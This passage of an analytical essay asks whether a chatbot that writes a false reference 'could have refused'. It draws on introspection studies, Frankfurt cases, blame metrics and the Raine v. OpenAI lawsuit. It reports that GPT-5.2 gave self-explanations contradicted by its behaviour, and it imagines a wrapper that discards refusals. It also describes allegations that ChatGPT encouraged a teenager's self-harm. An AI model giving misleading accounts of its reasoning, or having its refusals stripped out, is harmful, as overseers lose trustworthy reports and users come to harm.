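The usual test for privileged access compares a model's predictions about itself with those of a second model that has the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on 30,000 examples each of Llama's behaviour. The questions were about features of short replies, such as the second character. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

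In another experiment, further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour without including any questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of what it would do matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that the model wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

The researchers also tested predictions of replies that varied randomly, sampling both the predictions and the replies 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. On a task about animal names, the shares that Llama predicted for its own replies were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outside model's predictions.

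The advantage has limits. Before the special training, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Even after it, they couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the main character's name in a story. The researchers also trained Llama to predict whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, which is closer to the question about the landlord. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time.

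*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses work by Song and colleagues, who offer another explanation for the advantage. They argue that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond the effect of this similarity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

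Karvonen and colleagues tested claims similar to the one about the landlord. They looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations, changed the prompt and sampled new replies. In one case, Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked models whether changes like this would affect their behaviour. They counted a change as having an effect if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They excluded changes in between, so they would have left out the landlord example, where the refusal rate rises by 30 points.

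Without specific training, the models were poor at identifying what had influenced their answers. In one test, a user asked whether someone in a story had behaved badly and gave their own opinion. The researchers asked the model whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, although the correct answer was yes in exactly half the cases. Training Qwen3-8B on the results of prompt changes greatly improved its answers.

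But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two models, both predicted that model equally well, whichever model the data was about. Li and colleagues had found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models, on the narrower question of whether a hint had changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear when the questions are as varied as theirs.

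The best recent evidence for privileged access in models without such training comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked models to explain their answers to questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models used the explanations to predict the original model's answer when one or two facts about the patient changed. A model's own explanation removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model family, while an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. Self-explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

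Some self-explanations were also badly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its stated principle implied that it would go straight again.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a real advantage in self-prediction needn't involve introspection in the strong sense of a model representing its own internal states as such. The model might just run the hypothetical prompt through its usual processes and report the result, as Binder and colleagues themselves suggest. If it could reliably simulate its reply to prompt B this way, its claim about the landlord would still be good evidence, whether or not it was aware of its own states.

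The evidence suggests that a chatbot's claim about what it would have done is mostly a guess that an outsider could also make, perhaps with a small contribution from privileged access to its own workings. This often matters little in practice, because anyone who can ask the model how it would have answered a different prompt can usually send it that prompt instead. It matters more for questions that are hard to test by changing the prompt, such as whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected a reply.

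To separate the two views for refusals, testers could compare a model with several outsiders, from another company's model to an earlier version of the same model. They would train the model and the outsiders on the same records of the model's refusals, then ask each for the probability that the model would refuse new borderline requests, with and without a detail such as the landlord. If accuracy rose steadily with similarity to the model, and the model's own accuracy fit that trend, its statements would deserve no more trust than a very similar model's. If the model did clearly better than the trend predicted, and other models also did when their own refusals were the ones being predicted, that would be good evidence of privileged access.

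## Blame and alternative possibilities

Suppose an employer hires the user on the strength of the false reference, discovers the truth and blames the chatbot. Part of the employer's case might go like this:

1. Someone is to blame for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.
2. The model could have refused.
3. So the model meets this condition for blame.

Philosophers call the first premise the principle of alternative possibilities. Even if both premises are true, the model may not be to blame, because the principle gives only a necessary condition for blame. A coin that lands heads could have landed tails, but we don't blame it for landing heads. To be blameworthy, the model would also need, at least, to be the kind of thing that can be responsible and to have some grasp of what it was doing.

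"Could" must also mean the same in both premises, and the two are hard to satisfy together.

| Reading | Could the model have refused prompt A? | Is this the alternative that blame requires? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes at temperature 1, no at temperature 0 | Doubtful, since the coin has it too |
| Deterministic | Depends on the account of "could" | Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree |
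| Different prompt | It might have, if the user had mentioned the landlord | Too weak, since people who act under threat would also have acted differently without the threat |
| Ability | Yes, if it refuses such requests reliably enough | The most plausible candidate |

On the chance reading, an operator could clear the model of blame by setting the temperature to zero. That would be a strange excuse, since the change only makes the letter more certain. The ability reading fits our ordinary judgments better. We don't blame someone who can't swim for failing to rescue a drowning child, but we might well blame a good swimmer who stayed on the bank, even if we were sure he would stay there.

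Susan Wolf thinks the principle is true of blame but not of praise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a woman is so decent that she can't bring herself to cheat, gaining the ability to cheat wouldn't make her freer. But it would be unreasonable to blame someone who was psychologically unable to act on the reasons against cheating. On this view, a model could deserve credit for refusing even if it couldn't have complied, but it wouldn't deserve blame for writing a letter if it couldn't have refused.

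### Black, Jones and the wrapper

*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that the principle is false. In its first example, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones does it for his original reasons. The threat would have been enough to make him do it, but it isn't why he did it, so it doesn't seem to excuse him.

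A defender of the principle can answer that Jones could still have defied the threat. Frankfurt therefore changes the story. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. He watches Jones and will step in, perhaps by hypnotizing him or manipulating his brain directly, only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides by himself to do it, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black there.

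Frankfurt argues that Black's presence plays no part in why Jones acted. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. A fact that doesn't help explain what someone did shouldn't affect whether we blame them for it.

Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place, and such a machine is easy to build for a language model. Suppose the operator adds a wrapper, a small program around the model that discards any refusal and draws again. With prompt A, the user can then never get a refusal, and gets the letter with probability 0.75 and a question with probability 0.25. A stricter wrapper that also discarded questions would make the letter certain, after 1.67 draws on average. In the actual run, the first reply was the letter, so the wrapper did nothing. Without it, the same network and the same draw would have produced the same letter.

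If the model would have been to blame without the wrapper, it is hard to see how a wrapper that did nothing could excuse it. But Frankfurt's case can refute the principle because nearly everyone agrees that Jones is responsible. There is no such agreement about the model, so its case shows only that the wrapper doesn't change whether, or how much, the model is to blame.

Some philosophers, including Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin, argue that Jones had the ability to do otherwise. In their view, Black would have stopped him from using it but didn't take it away, just as masking a disposition doesn't remove it. The same argument applies to the wrapper. If they are right, neither story is a counterexample to the principle on the ability reading.

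### What the wrapper leaves open

Frankfurt admits that it is "in a way up to" Jones whether he acts on his own or because Black intervenes. Some defenders of the principle say this is the alternative that matters, since Jones didn't have to do the deed of his own accord. Critics answer that this alternative is too slight to make anyone responsible. In one version of the case, Black relies on a twitch that always crosses Jones's face before he makes a certain decision, and Jones may have no control over it.

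This defence works better for the model. It had a 0.2 probability of writing a complete refusal, which the wrapper would then have thrown away. If someone steals your letter of resignation from the post, you have still tried to resign. Similarly, the network could have produced a refusal even though the product could not have delivered one. An engineer could shrink this alternative by having the wrapper act sooner. In the version where the letter opens with "Dear", the wrapper could draw again as soon as any other first token appears. The remaining alternative would be a single token, which might have been the start of a question rather than a refusal.

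David Widerker, Carl Ginet and Robert Kane raised a different objection, a dilemma about the sign that Black relies on. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something had already determined his decision, and an incompatibilist won't agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones might show the sign that reassures Black and then decide the other way, so he has an alternative.

To act before the first token, the wrapper would also need a sign that the model was going to refuse. The network's internal state can't supply one, because at temperature 1 it is the same whether the reply turns out to be a letter, a refusal or a question. But the wrapper could use the seed to compute the draw in advance and, if the result was 0.71, which means a refusal, substitute another seed. In that case, though, the original seed had already settled the reply, and an incompatibilist will say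 that this alone clears the model of blame. If the sampler used radioactive decay instead, the wrapper couldn't predict the draw. It would have to wait for it, and by then a refusal could have begun.

The dilemma therefore applies to the model as much as to Jones, and so does John Martin Fischer's reply. He claims that if determinism excuses people, it isn't because it takes away their alternatives, though he doesn't claim that the example by itself proves that a determined agent can be responsible. An incompatibilist who excuses the model must likewise point to how the seed produced the letter, not to the idle wrapper.

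Other defenders of Frankfurt avoid the need for a sign by closing off the alternatives from the start. A top-p cut-off of 0.5 does this for prompt A, because it leaves only the letter. If the draw was 0.3, the sampler would have picked the letter even without the cut-off. If it was 0.71, the model wrote the letter only because the cut-off had removed the refusal. Frankfurt's own replacement for the principle is that people aren't responsible for what they did if they did it only because they could not have done otherwise. By that rule, the cut-off might excuse the model in the 40% of runs with a draw above 0.6 but not in the others, although no run could have ended in a refusal. (This assumes that we can keep the draw when we imagine the cut-off gone. On Beckers's account there is nothing to keep, so the rule can't sort the runs this way.)

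In *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, Steward defends the principle on different grounds. She argues that being the source of an action already involves the power not to do it, and that Jones exercises this power even with Black in the background. If she is right, a model without the power to refrain from writing the letter wouldn't be its source in the sense that blame requires, so we can't establish that the model was the source without also establishing that it had an alternative.

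### Rewinding the world

An alternative can also make blame harder to justify. Peter van Inwagen imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie, and that nothing determines her choice in advance. She lies, and God then returns the universe to its state just before her choice and lets events run again, thousands of times. Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* illustrates this with 35 lies in the first 100 replays, 326 in 1,000 and 3,076 in 10,000. The share seems to be settling at about 30%. Van Inwagen concludes that Alice had a 30% chance of lying each time, including the first, so her lie was like the result of tossing a biased coin and was not a free act.

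Buchak objects that the share of lies need not settle. The law of large numbers, which implies that it will, applies only to events that already have a definite probability, and whether Alice's choice has one is the point at issue. She might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The share of lies would keep swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11.

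This objection doesn't apply to the model, because its network computes the probabilities before the sampler draws. Anyone with access to the model can also carry out the experiment by rerunning prompt A with new seeds. In 1,000 reruns there will be about 200 refusals, and 95% of such batches will contain between roughly 175 and 225. *The replay argument against agential control* (Pruss 2022) distinguishes three possible results of a replay: the share of a given outcome settles between 0 and 1, every replay goes the same way, or the share never settles. A model gives the first result at temperature 1 and the second at temperature 0, but it can't give the third, which would suit Buchak's free agent.

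Buchak also considers chances that depend on what someone else freely does. If there is a definite chance that Alice will lie given something Mary does, people who think chance rules out freedom will presumably say that Alice isn't free once Mary has done it. The user who sends prompt A is in Mary's position, since sending it gives refusal a chance of exactly 0.2.

Mark Balaguer and Timothy O'Connor, among others, deny that chance rules out freedom. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, thinks they face a further problem, because those who locate free will in undetermined actions can't plausibly distinguish these from openly randomised outcomes. The comparison is surprising when applied to a person and needs an argument, but it literally describes how the model's sampler works.

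When a model refuses a request in one run and complies with the same request in another, only the random draws differ, so the network isn't the source of the difference. If "the model" includes the sampler, the difference does come from inside the model, but from a part that doesn't process what the user asked for.

One reply is that we should judge the whole distribution, which expresses the model's character. Refusal was unlikely on prompt A because of how the network was trained, not because of the sampler, and another network might have refused 99% of the time. We judge people this way too. If a colleague covers for his friends' lies four times out of five, we think badly of the habit, even if which lies he covers for depends on his mood.

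This is a reasonable way to assess a model, but we are then blaming the model for its distribution of responses rather than for a particular response. The runs in which the model refused and those in which it complied came from the same distribution, so we should judge them the same way, and a user who received a refusal has no reason to think better of the model. On the chance reading, the principle excuses a model with no chance of refusing but not one with a 0.2 chance, whereas if we judge the distribution, the model that never refuses is the worse of the two.

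### Responding to reasons

Refusal is more likely on prompt B than on prompt A because of how the network responds to the prompts, not because of luck. Responses of this kind are central to the theory that Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

They separate two kinds of control. Regulative control is the power both to do something and not to do it. Guidance control concerns only how the actual action came about, and they think it is enough for responsibility. An agent has guidance control when the mechanism, meaning whatever process actually produced the action, is the agent's own and responds to reasons.

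The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Frank Zappa playing the banjo. Jerry Garcia will manipulate him into continuing if he shows any sign of stopping, so Zappa can't stop, even if Jimi Hendrix asks him to play the guitar. But to find out whether Zappa's mechanism responds to reasons, we leave Garcia out and ask what Zappa would do if Hendrix asked. If he would switch to the guitar, he has guidance control over his banjo playing. For the model, we leave out the wrapper and ask what the network and sampler would do with other prompts.

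Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an understandable pattern, and to act on a sufficient reason in at least some possible case. If it had to respond perfectly, nobody would ever be to blame for ignoring a good reason. For a model that samples its replies, their requirement means the chance of refusal should change when the reasons change.

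Prompt B gives the model a reason to refuse, because a landlord who relies on a false letter may lose money. The chance of refusal rises from 0.2 on prompt A to 0.5 on prompt B. We would expect this rise if the model responds to that reason, but also if it responds to the word "landlord". In this invented example, two models have the same chances of refusal on prompts A and B but different chances on other prompts.

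| Request | Model that responds to the reason | Model that responds to the word |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt B, which says a landlord will rely on the letter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt A, plus "The person letting me a flat will go by what it says" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt A, plus "My landlord is visiting, so please be quick" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Prompt A, but the user really held the job | 0.01 | 0.2 |

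The third request keeps the reason without the word, and the fourth does the reverse. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying also compares relevant and irrelevant changes, but they use it to find out what a refusal was directed at. Here we want to assess the letter. If the process that wrote it would not have done so given a stronger reason, the model had some control over writing it, even at temperature zero.

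Real models probably fall somewhere between the two in the table. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, lists findings that models can fail to notice when someone violates human values, that the values they express can depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and that their moral judgments can be inconsistent from case to case. It treats these failures as evidence against robust moral competence, but they don't show that models never respond to reasons. People's moral judgments also shift with wording, so the important question is how much of a model's behaviour the reasons explain, and for which requests.

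Responding to reasons may not be enough to make a person responsible if someone else installed the mechanism that does the responding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes an argument by Derk Pereboom that uses four cases in which a man commits murder. In the first, scientists produce his every decision by stimulating his brain. In the second, they programmed his character years earlier. In the third, his community indoctrinated him as a child, and in the fourth he had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks the man isn't responsible in the first case and finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, so he concludes that the man isn't responsible in the fourth.

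A trained model most resembles the man in the second case, since developers shaped its tendencies on purpose before anyone used it. Frankfurt would not count this as an excuse, because he holds that a manipulator can give someone a new character and that the person is then responsible for acting on it. Fischer and Ravizza think history matters because the mechanism must be the agent's own, and people make their mechanisms their own partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets for blame. A chatbot will readily write that it accepts the blame for a letter, but it would probably write this whatever mechanism had produced the letter.

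### Whether a model can be to blame at all

List sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts on something like beliefs and goals. It must have alternatives to choose between, at the level of description we use for agents. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. He spells this out with two counterfactuals: the agent would not have performed the action without the mental state behind it, and would still have performed it in similar circumstances with the same state.

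Suppose the state behind the letter was an aim to please the user. At temperature 1, reruns of prompt A start from the same internal state, but 40% of them don't end in the letter, so the second counterfactual looks false. At temperature zero, all the reruns end in the letter. Random sampling therefore gives the model more alternatives on the chance reading but less causal control. A model that first writes out a decision to comply may have more of this control, if the letter nearly always follows the decision.

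A system that meets all three conditions still might not be to blame. List separates free will from the capacity for moral responsibility, which also requires moral cognition. He suggests that animals may have free will without having that capacity. He doesn't require consciousness for free will, and he doesn't rule out free will in a chatbot because it does nothing until someone prompts it, since its agency could be dormant between prompts, like a hibernating animal's. He concludes only that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility.

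Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents can be accountable without being responsible. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is a source of moral good or evil. Responsibility requires mental states such as intentions, which they didn't think every moral agent must have. They said that artificial agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", as List quotes them, but they didn't infer that such agents deserve blame. They thought the suitable response to a harmful agent is to modify, disconnect or delete it.

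For the false reference, this means finding out how often the model writes such letters and retraining it if the rate is too high. We can do this without settling whether the model had an alternative in any deep sense. The proposal's weakness is that we treat faulty brakes in much the same way. Floridi and Sanders can point out that brakes don't adapt to their surroundings or change their own behaviour, but that difference, though real, doesn't obviously make the response to the model a moral one.

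The dispute has continued over language models, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that AI systems could in principle be moral agents if their organisation is complex enough, because moral agency consists in capacities such as rationality and normative judgment. The other denies that current systems qualify, arguing that they lack consciousness or moral understanding, or that they act in accordance with reasons but not for those reasons.

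Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, belongs to the second camp. He cites Boland's *Moral Responsibility or Obedience* (2025) as part of a growing tendency to attribute agency and moral responsibility to language models, which he argues is a mistake. In his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own, and this requires thoughts that have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's words are like that reading, so we can call the letter dishonest, but the model didn't commit itself to anything by writing it.

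He also denies that sampling adds what is missing, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain without making anyone its author. This is a good objection to basing blame on the chance reading alone, but it doesn't apply to List or to Fischer and Ravizza, who don't rely on randomness.

Keshet also argues that models fail even a compatibilist test such as Fischer and Ravizza's, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they don't recognise reasons as reasons. His example is a model that writes that people ought to keep their promises, later justifies breaking them in another context, and cannot reconcile the two. But a system that learned from statistics could still respond to reasons. Whether a model does depends on how its replies change when the reasons change, which testers can measure.

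Keshet's claim that nothing has meaning for the model is harder to test. He accepts that explaining a model's behaviour by beliefs and goals, as List does, can help us predict it, but he denies that this shows the model's states mean anything to it. Keshet and List could therefore agree on every result in the table of invented requests and still disagree about whether the model can deserve blame. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems.

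## Causation by developers, deployers and users

When people complain that a chatbot could have refused, they often mean that someone could have made it refuse. The developer could have trained the model differently before the user asked for the false reference, and the company that deployed it could have added an instruction or a filter. The user could have decided not to ask. Even the employer who hired the user because of the letter could have phoned the firm named in it.

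### The but-for test

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The user's request passes because the letter would not have been written without it. Many remote conditions also pass, such as the invention of the transistor. Courts use the test only to rule out candidates, and then consider other matters, such as whether someone was at fault and could have foreseen the harm.

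People usually complain that developers and deployers left something out, such as an instruction to decline requests for false references. Without the user's request, there would be no false reference letter, but adding the instruction may only make the letter less likely. The test for causation requires a yes or no answer, and the best available answer may be a probability.

The but-for test also gives the wrong result when several safeguards fail together. Suppose the operator runs three automatic checks, each from a different supplier, on every letter and blocks a letter only if at least two checks flag it. None of them flags the false reference. The letter would still have gone out if only one check had flagged it, so no single check's failure is a but-for cause. Each supplier can truthfully say that its own failure made no difference, even though the letter went out because the checks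 failed.

A similar excuse is that another chatbot would have written the letter anyway. Suppose the user sent the request to two chatbots and closed the second window when the first letter arrived. The first chatbot's letter isn't a but-for cause of the user having a letter, because the second chatbot would have supplied one, but the employer still read the letter that the first chatbot wrote.

### Degree of responsibility

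Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with such cases by changing other facts as well. Roughly, something is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some set of other changes. (Further conditions keep out irrelevant factors.) Its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make it decisive. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0.

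The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the winner gets all 11, five other people must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 victory, k is 500 and each vote scores 1/501.

The same calculation works for the three silent checks.

| Objections needed to block the letter | Is each silence a but-for cause? | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each silent check |
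|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Two | No | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three | No | 2 | 1/3 |

If one objection would have blocked the letter, each check could have stopped it alone, so each scores 1. If two were needed, a check could have made the difference only if one other had also objected, so each scores 1/2. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, since three checks can each score 1. A high score also doesn't mean that the operator chose a bad rule, since the most cautious of the three rules, blocking a letter on a single objection, gives the highest scores when every check fails.

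The pattern reverses when the checks work. If all three object and one objection is enough to block the letter, each scores only 1/3 for blocking it, because any one objection would be decisive only if the other two were missing. Chockler and Halpern treat such low scores as a sign of fault tolerance, since the system can lose two parts and still work.

With the two chatbots, the score depends on which imagined situations we allow. If we hold fixed that the second chatbot delivered no letter, the first one's letter was decisive and scores 1. But it is odd to imagine the first chatbot refusing while the second, which works, still delivers nothing. If we rule out that situation, we have to suppose that the user never asked the second chatbot, and the score falls to 1/2. The first chatbot's letter is a cause either way.

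*Responsibility* here is a technical term for how close a factor came to being decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that this score ignores how many decisive groups a factor belongs to. Suppose blocking a letter requires objections from a human reviewer and at least one of two filters. If none of them objects, each scores 1/2, although the reviewer belongs to both pairs that could have blocked the letter and each filter belongs to only one. The paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a member's contribution over every order in which the group could assemble, and this gives the reviewer 2/3 and each filter 1/6.

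Where the but-for test fails, lawyers can use Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the structural approach. When blocking the letter takes two objections, any two of the three silent checks are enough to let it through, and each is necessary to its pair. All three are therefore causes, but the NESS test doesn't by itself give them scores.

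Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone had reason to expect. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Blame is the expected degree of responsibility, calculated before the act, so each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

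Suppose one objection is enough to stop a letter, and a supplier thought there was a 90% chance that another check would catch any false reference its own check missed. Its degree of blame is then only 0.1. This makes relying on other people's safeguards look like a good excuse, and if all three suppliers reason this way, each gets a low degree of blame for a letter that any of them could have stopped. Chockler and Halpern answer that we may use what someone should have believed instead of what they did believe. If an afternoon of testing would have shown that all three checks miss the same letters, the supplier should have expected the others to fail too, and its degree of blame rises towards 1.

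### Blame and the cost of prevention

None of these scores takes account of what prevention would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include it. They compare the chance of harm under the choice someone made with the chance under each alternative, and reduce the result if the alternative was expensive:

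blameworthiness = (reduction in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost) / N.

If an alternative would not have reduced the chance of harm, the first factor is zero. If it would have cost no more than the action taken, the extra cost is zero. N is a number larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure among the alternatives.

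In the running example, the developer released the model without a standing instruction, and the chance of a false letter was 0.6. Suppose an instruction would have cut that chance to 0.3 but imposed a burden of 2, because the model would also have refused some honest requests. Having a person review each letter would have cut it to 0.05 but imposed a burden of 8.

| Alternative | Reduction in the chance of a false letter | Extra cost | Blameworthiness, N = 10 | Blameworthiness, N = 100 |
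|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | 0.30 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Human review | 0.55 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The developer's blameworthiness is 0.24 when N is 10, for leaving out the cheap instruction, and 0.51 when N is 100, for not paying for review. We cannot determine the right N by measurement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective, and they expect it to vary with the situation. When people use the formula and disagree about a developer, they must at least say whether they disagree about the risk or about how much expense is reasonable.

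They also allow us to judge a person using probabilities other than the person's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, but we wouldn't judge him by that estimate. For a developer, the natural probability to use is the refusal rate that competent testing would have shown before release.

The measure can give every member of a group zero blameworthiness even when the group could have prevented the outcome. If blocking takes two objections and a supplier is sure that the other checks won't raise any, its own objection would change nothing, so its blameworthiness is zero. The same holds for the other two suppliers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which many fishermen overfish and each rightly expects the others to do so. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen have a blameworthiness close to 1, since together they could have saved the fish stock.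 They suggest using Chockler and Halpern's scores to divide this blameworthiness among the fishermen but leave the details to later research.

### Whether an instruction would have prevented the letter

Judging a developer's blameworthiness means asking what was likely to follow from its choice. A court hearing a claim for compensation usually starts from the harm and works back. It knows that the model wrote the letter and asks whether the missing precaution would have prevented it.

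Suppose the standing instruction would have changed the chances of the three replies from those of prompt A to those of prompt B, lowering the chance of compliance from 0.6 to 0.3. The probability that the model would not have written the letter is then 0.7 (1 − 0.3) if we imagine a fresh, independent draw, and 0.5 if we keep the original noise and use the Gumbel-max rule. Depending on the mechanism, it could be anything from 0.5 to 1.

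The lower bound assumes that the two sets of draws overlap as much as possible. With the instruction, 30% of draws lead to the letter. If all of these are among the 60% that led to the letter without it, half of the original letters would still have appeared. Gumbel-max gives this answer because compliance is the reply whose probability falls by the largest factor.

In US civil cases, a claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not (a probability above 0.5). The claimant therefore wins if we assume a fresh draw, which gives 0.7, and loses if we assume Gumbel-max, which gives exactly 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the example is not a statement of law. No rule of evidence specifies which assumption a court should make about a sampler.

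Both assumptions are easier to judge when the instruction has a different effect.

| Chance of compliance with the instruction | Fresh draw | Gumbel-max | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (all chances unchanged) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1 |

(The Gumbel-max figure in the last row assumes that compliance is still the reply whose probability falls by the largest factor.) In the top row, the instruction does nothing, yet a fresh draw gives it a 0.4 probability of preventing the letter. An extra full stop in the prompt would get the same figure. It seems wrong to hold a developer liable for leaving out something useless. A claimant who relies on the 0.7 should at least mention that a useless instruction would have scored 0.4.

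The bottom row shows that if an instruction cuts the chance of compliance by more than half, the probability of avoidance is above 0.5 whichever mechanism is assumed. A US appeals court used similar arithmetic in 1995 when it required statistical evidence that the drug Bendectin had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

Testing a model 100 times with an instruction and 100 times without it may not be enough to show that the instruction more than halves compliance. If a tester gets 60 letters in 100 runs without the instruction and 20 in 100 with it, the lower bound on the probability of avoidance is 0.67, with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.78. The same rates over 200 runs of each version would narrow the interval to about 0.55 to 0.75.

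Preventing the letter might not have prevented the harm either. After a refusal, the user could have reworded the request, tried another chatbot or written the letter himself. If there is a 0.7 chance that the instruction would have stopped the letter, and a 0.7 chance that the user would then have given up, the employer would have had only a 0.49 chance of avoiding the loss.

### Alternative designs in US law

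American product liability law has a concept similar to "the model could have refused". The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law that many state courts draw on, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A claimant who relies on this rule has to describe a specific alternative. "It should have been safer" is too vague to test, much like "the model would have refused if the user had asked differently".

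In California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Safer alternatives matter mainly under the risk–benefit test, which requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks once the claimant has shown that the design caused the injury.

Matthew and Maria Raine rely on both tests in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025). They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, gave him harmful information and encouragement over several months when it should have ended the conversations and directed him to help.

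Adam's parents argue that OpenAI already had an alternative to letting conversations about self-harm continue. ChatGPT refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books, and it refused when Adam asked for an image of a public figure. The parents say that OpenAI could have used the same technology to stop conversations about self-harm. They also say that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages without triggering any intervention.

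This is good evidence that OpenAI could build a product that refuses some kinds of request, but weaker evidence of how reliably the same methods would have worked in these conversations. A request for a whole book is easy to recognise, while a long conversation about someone's feelings may require a judgement at every turn. Refusals of copyrighted material aren't always dependable either, since almost nine in ten requests for it got inconsistent replies in Larsen's tests of four much smaller models.

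A second possible alternative is OpenAI's own earlier policy. According to TIME, its July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". Under the May 2024 guidelines, the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", though it was also told not to encourage self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports that the parents amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege a further weakening two months before the death. The old policy is strong evidence that refusal had already been considered, but finding out what GPT-4o would have done under the 2022 guidelines would require training a version of it on them. A court weighing risks against benefits would also have to consider that a refusal that ends the conversation could leave a person in distress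 with less support.

The parents also cite OpenAI's published test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on one measure of handling self-harm requests when testers sent single prompts, but 73.5% when they held conversations of several turns. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely in a way that hid the danger. The two tests may have differed in other ways too, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap shows why sending Adam's last message to the model in a new chat would be a poor test of what the model could have done in the original one.

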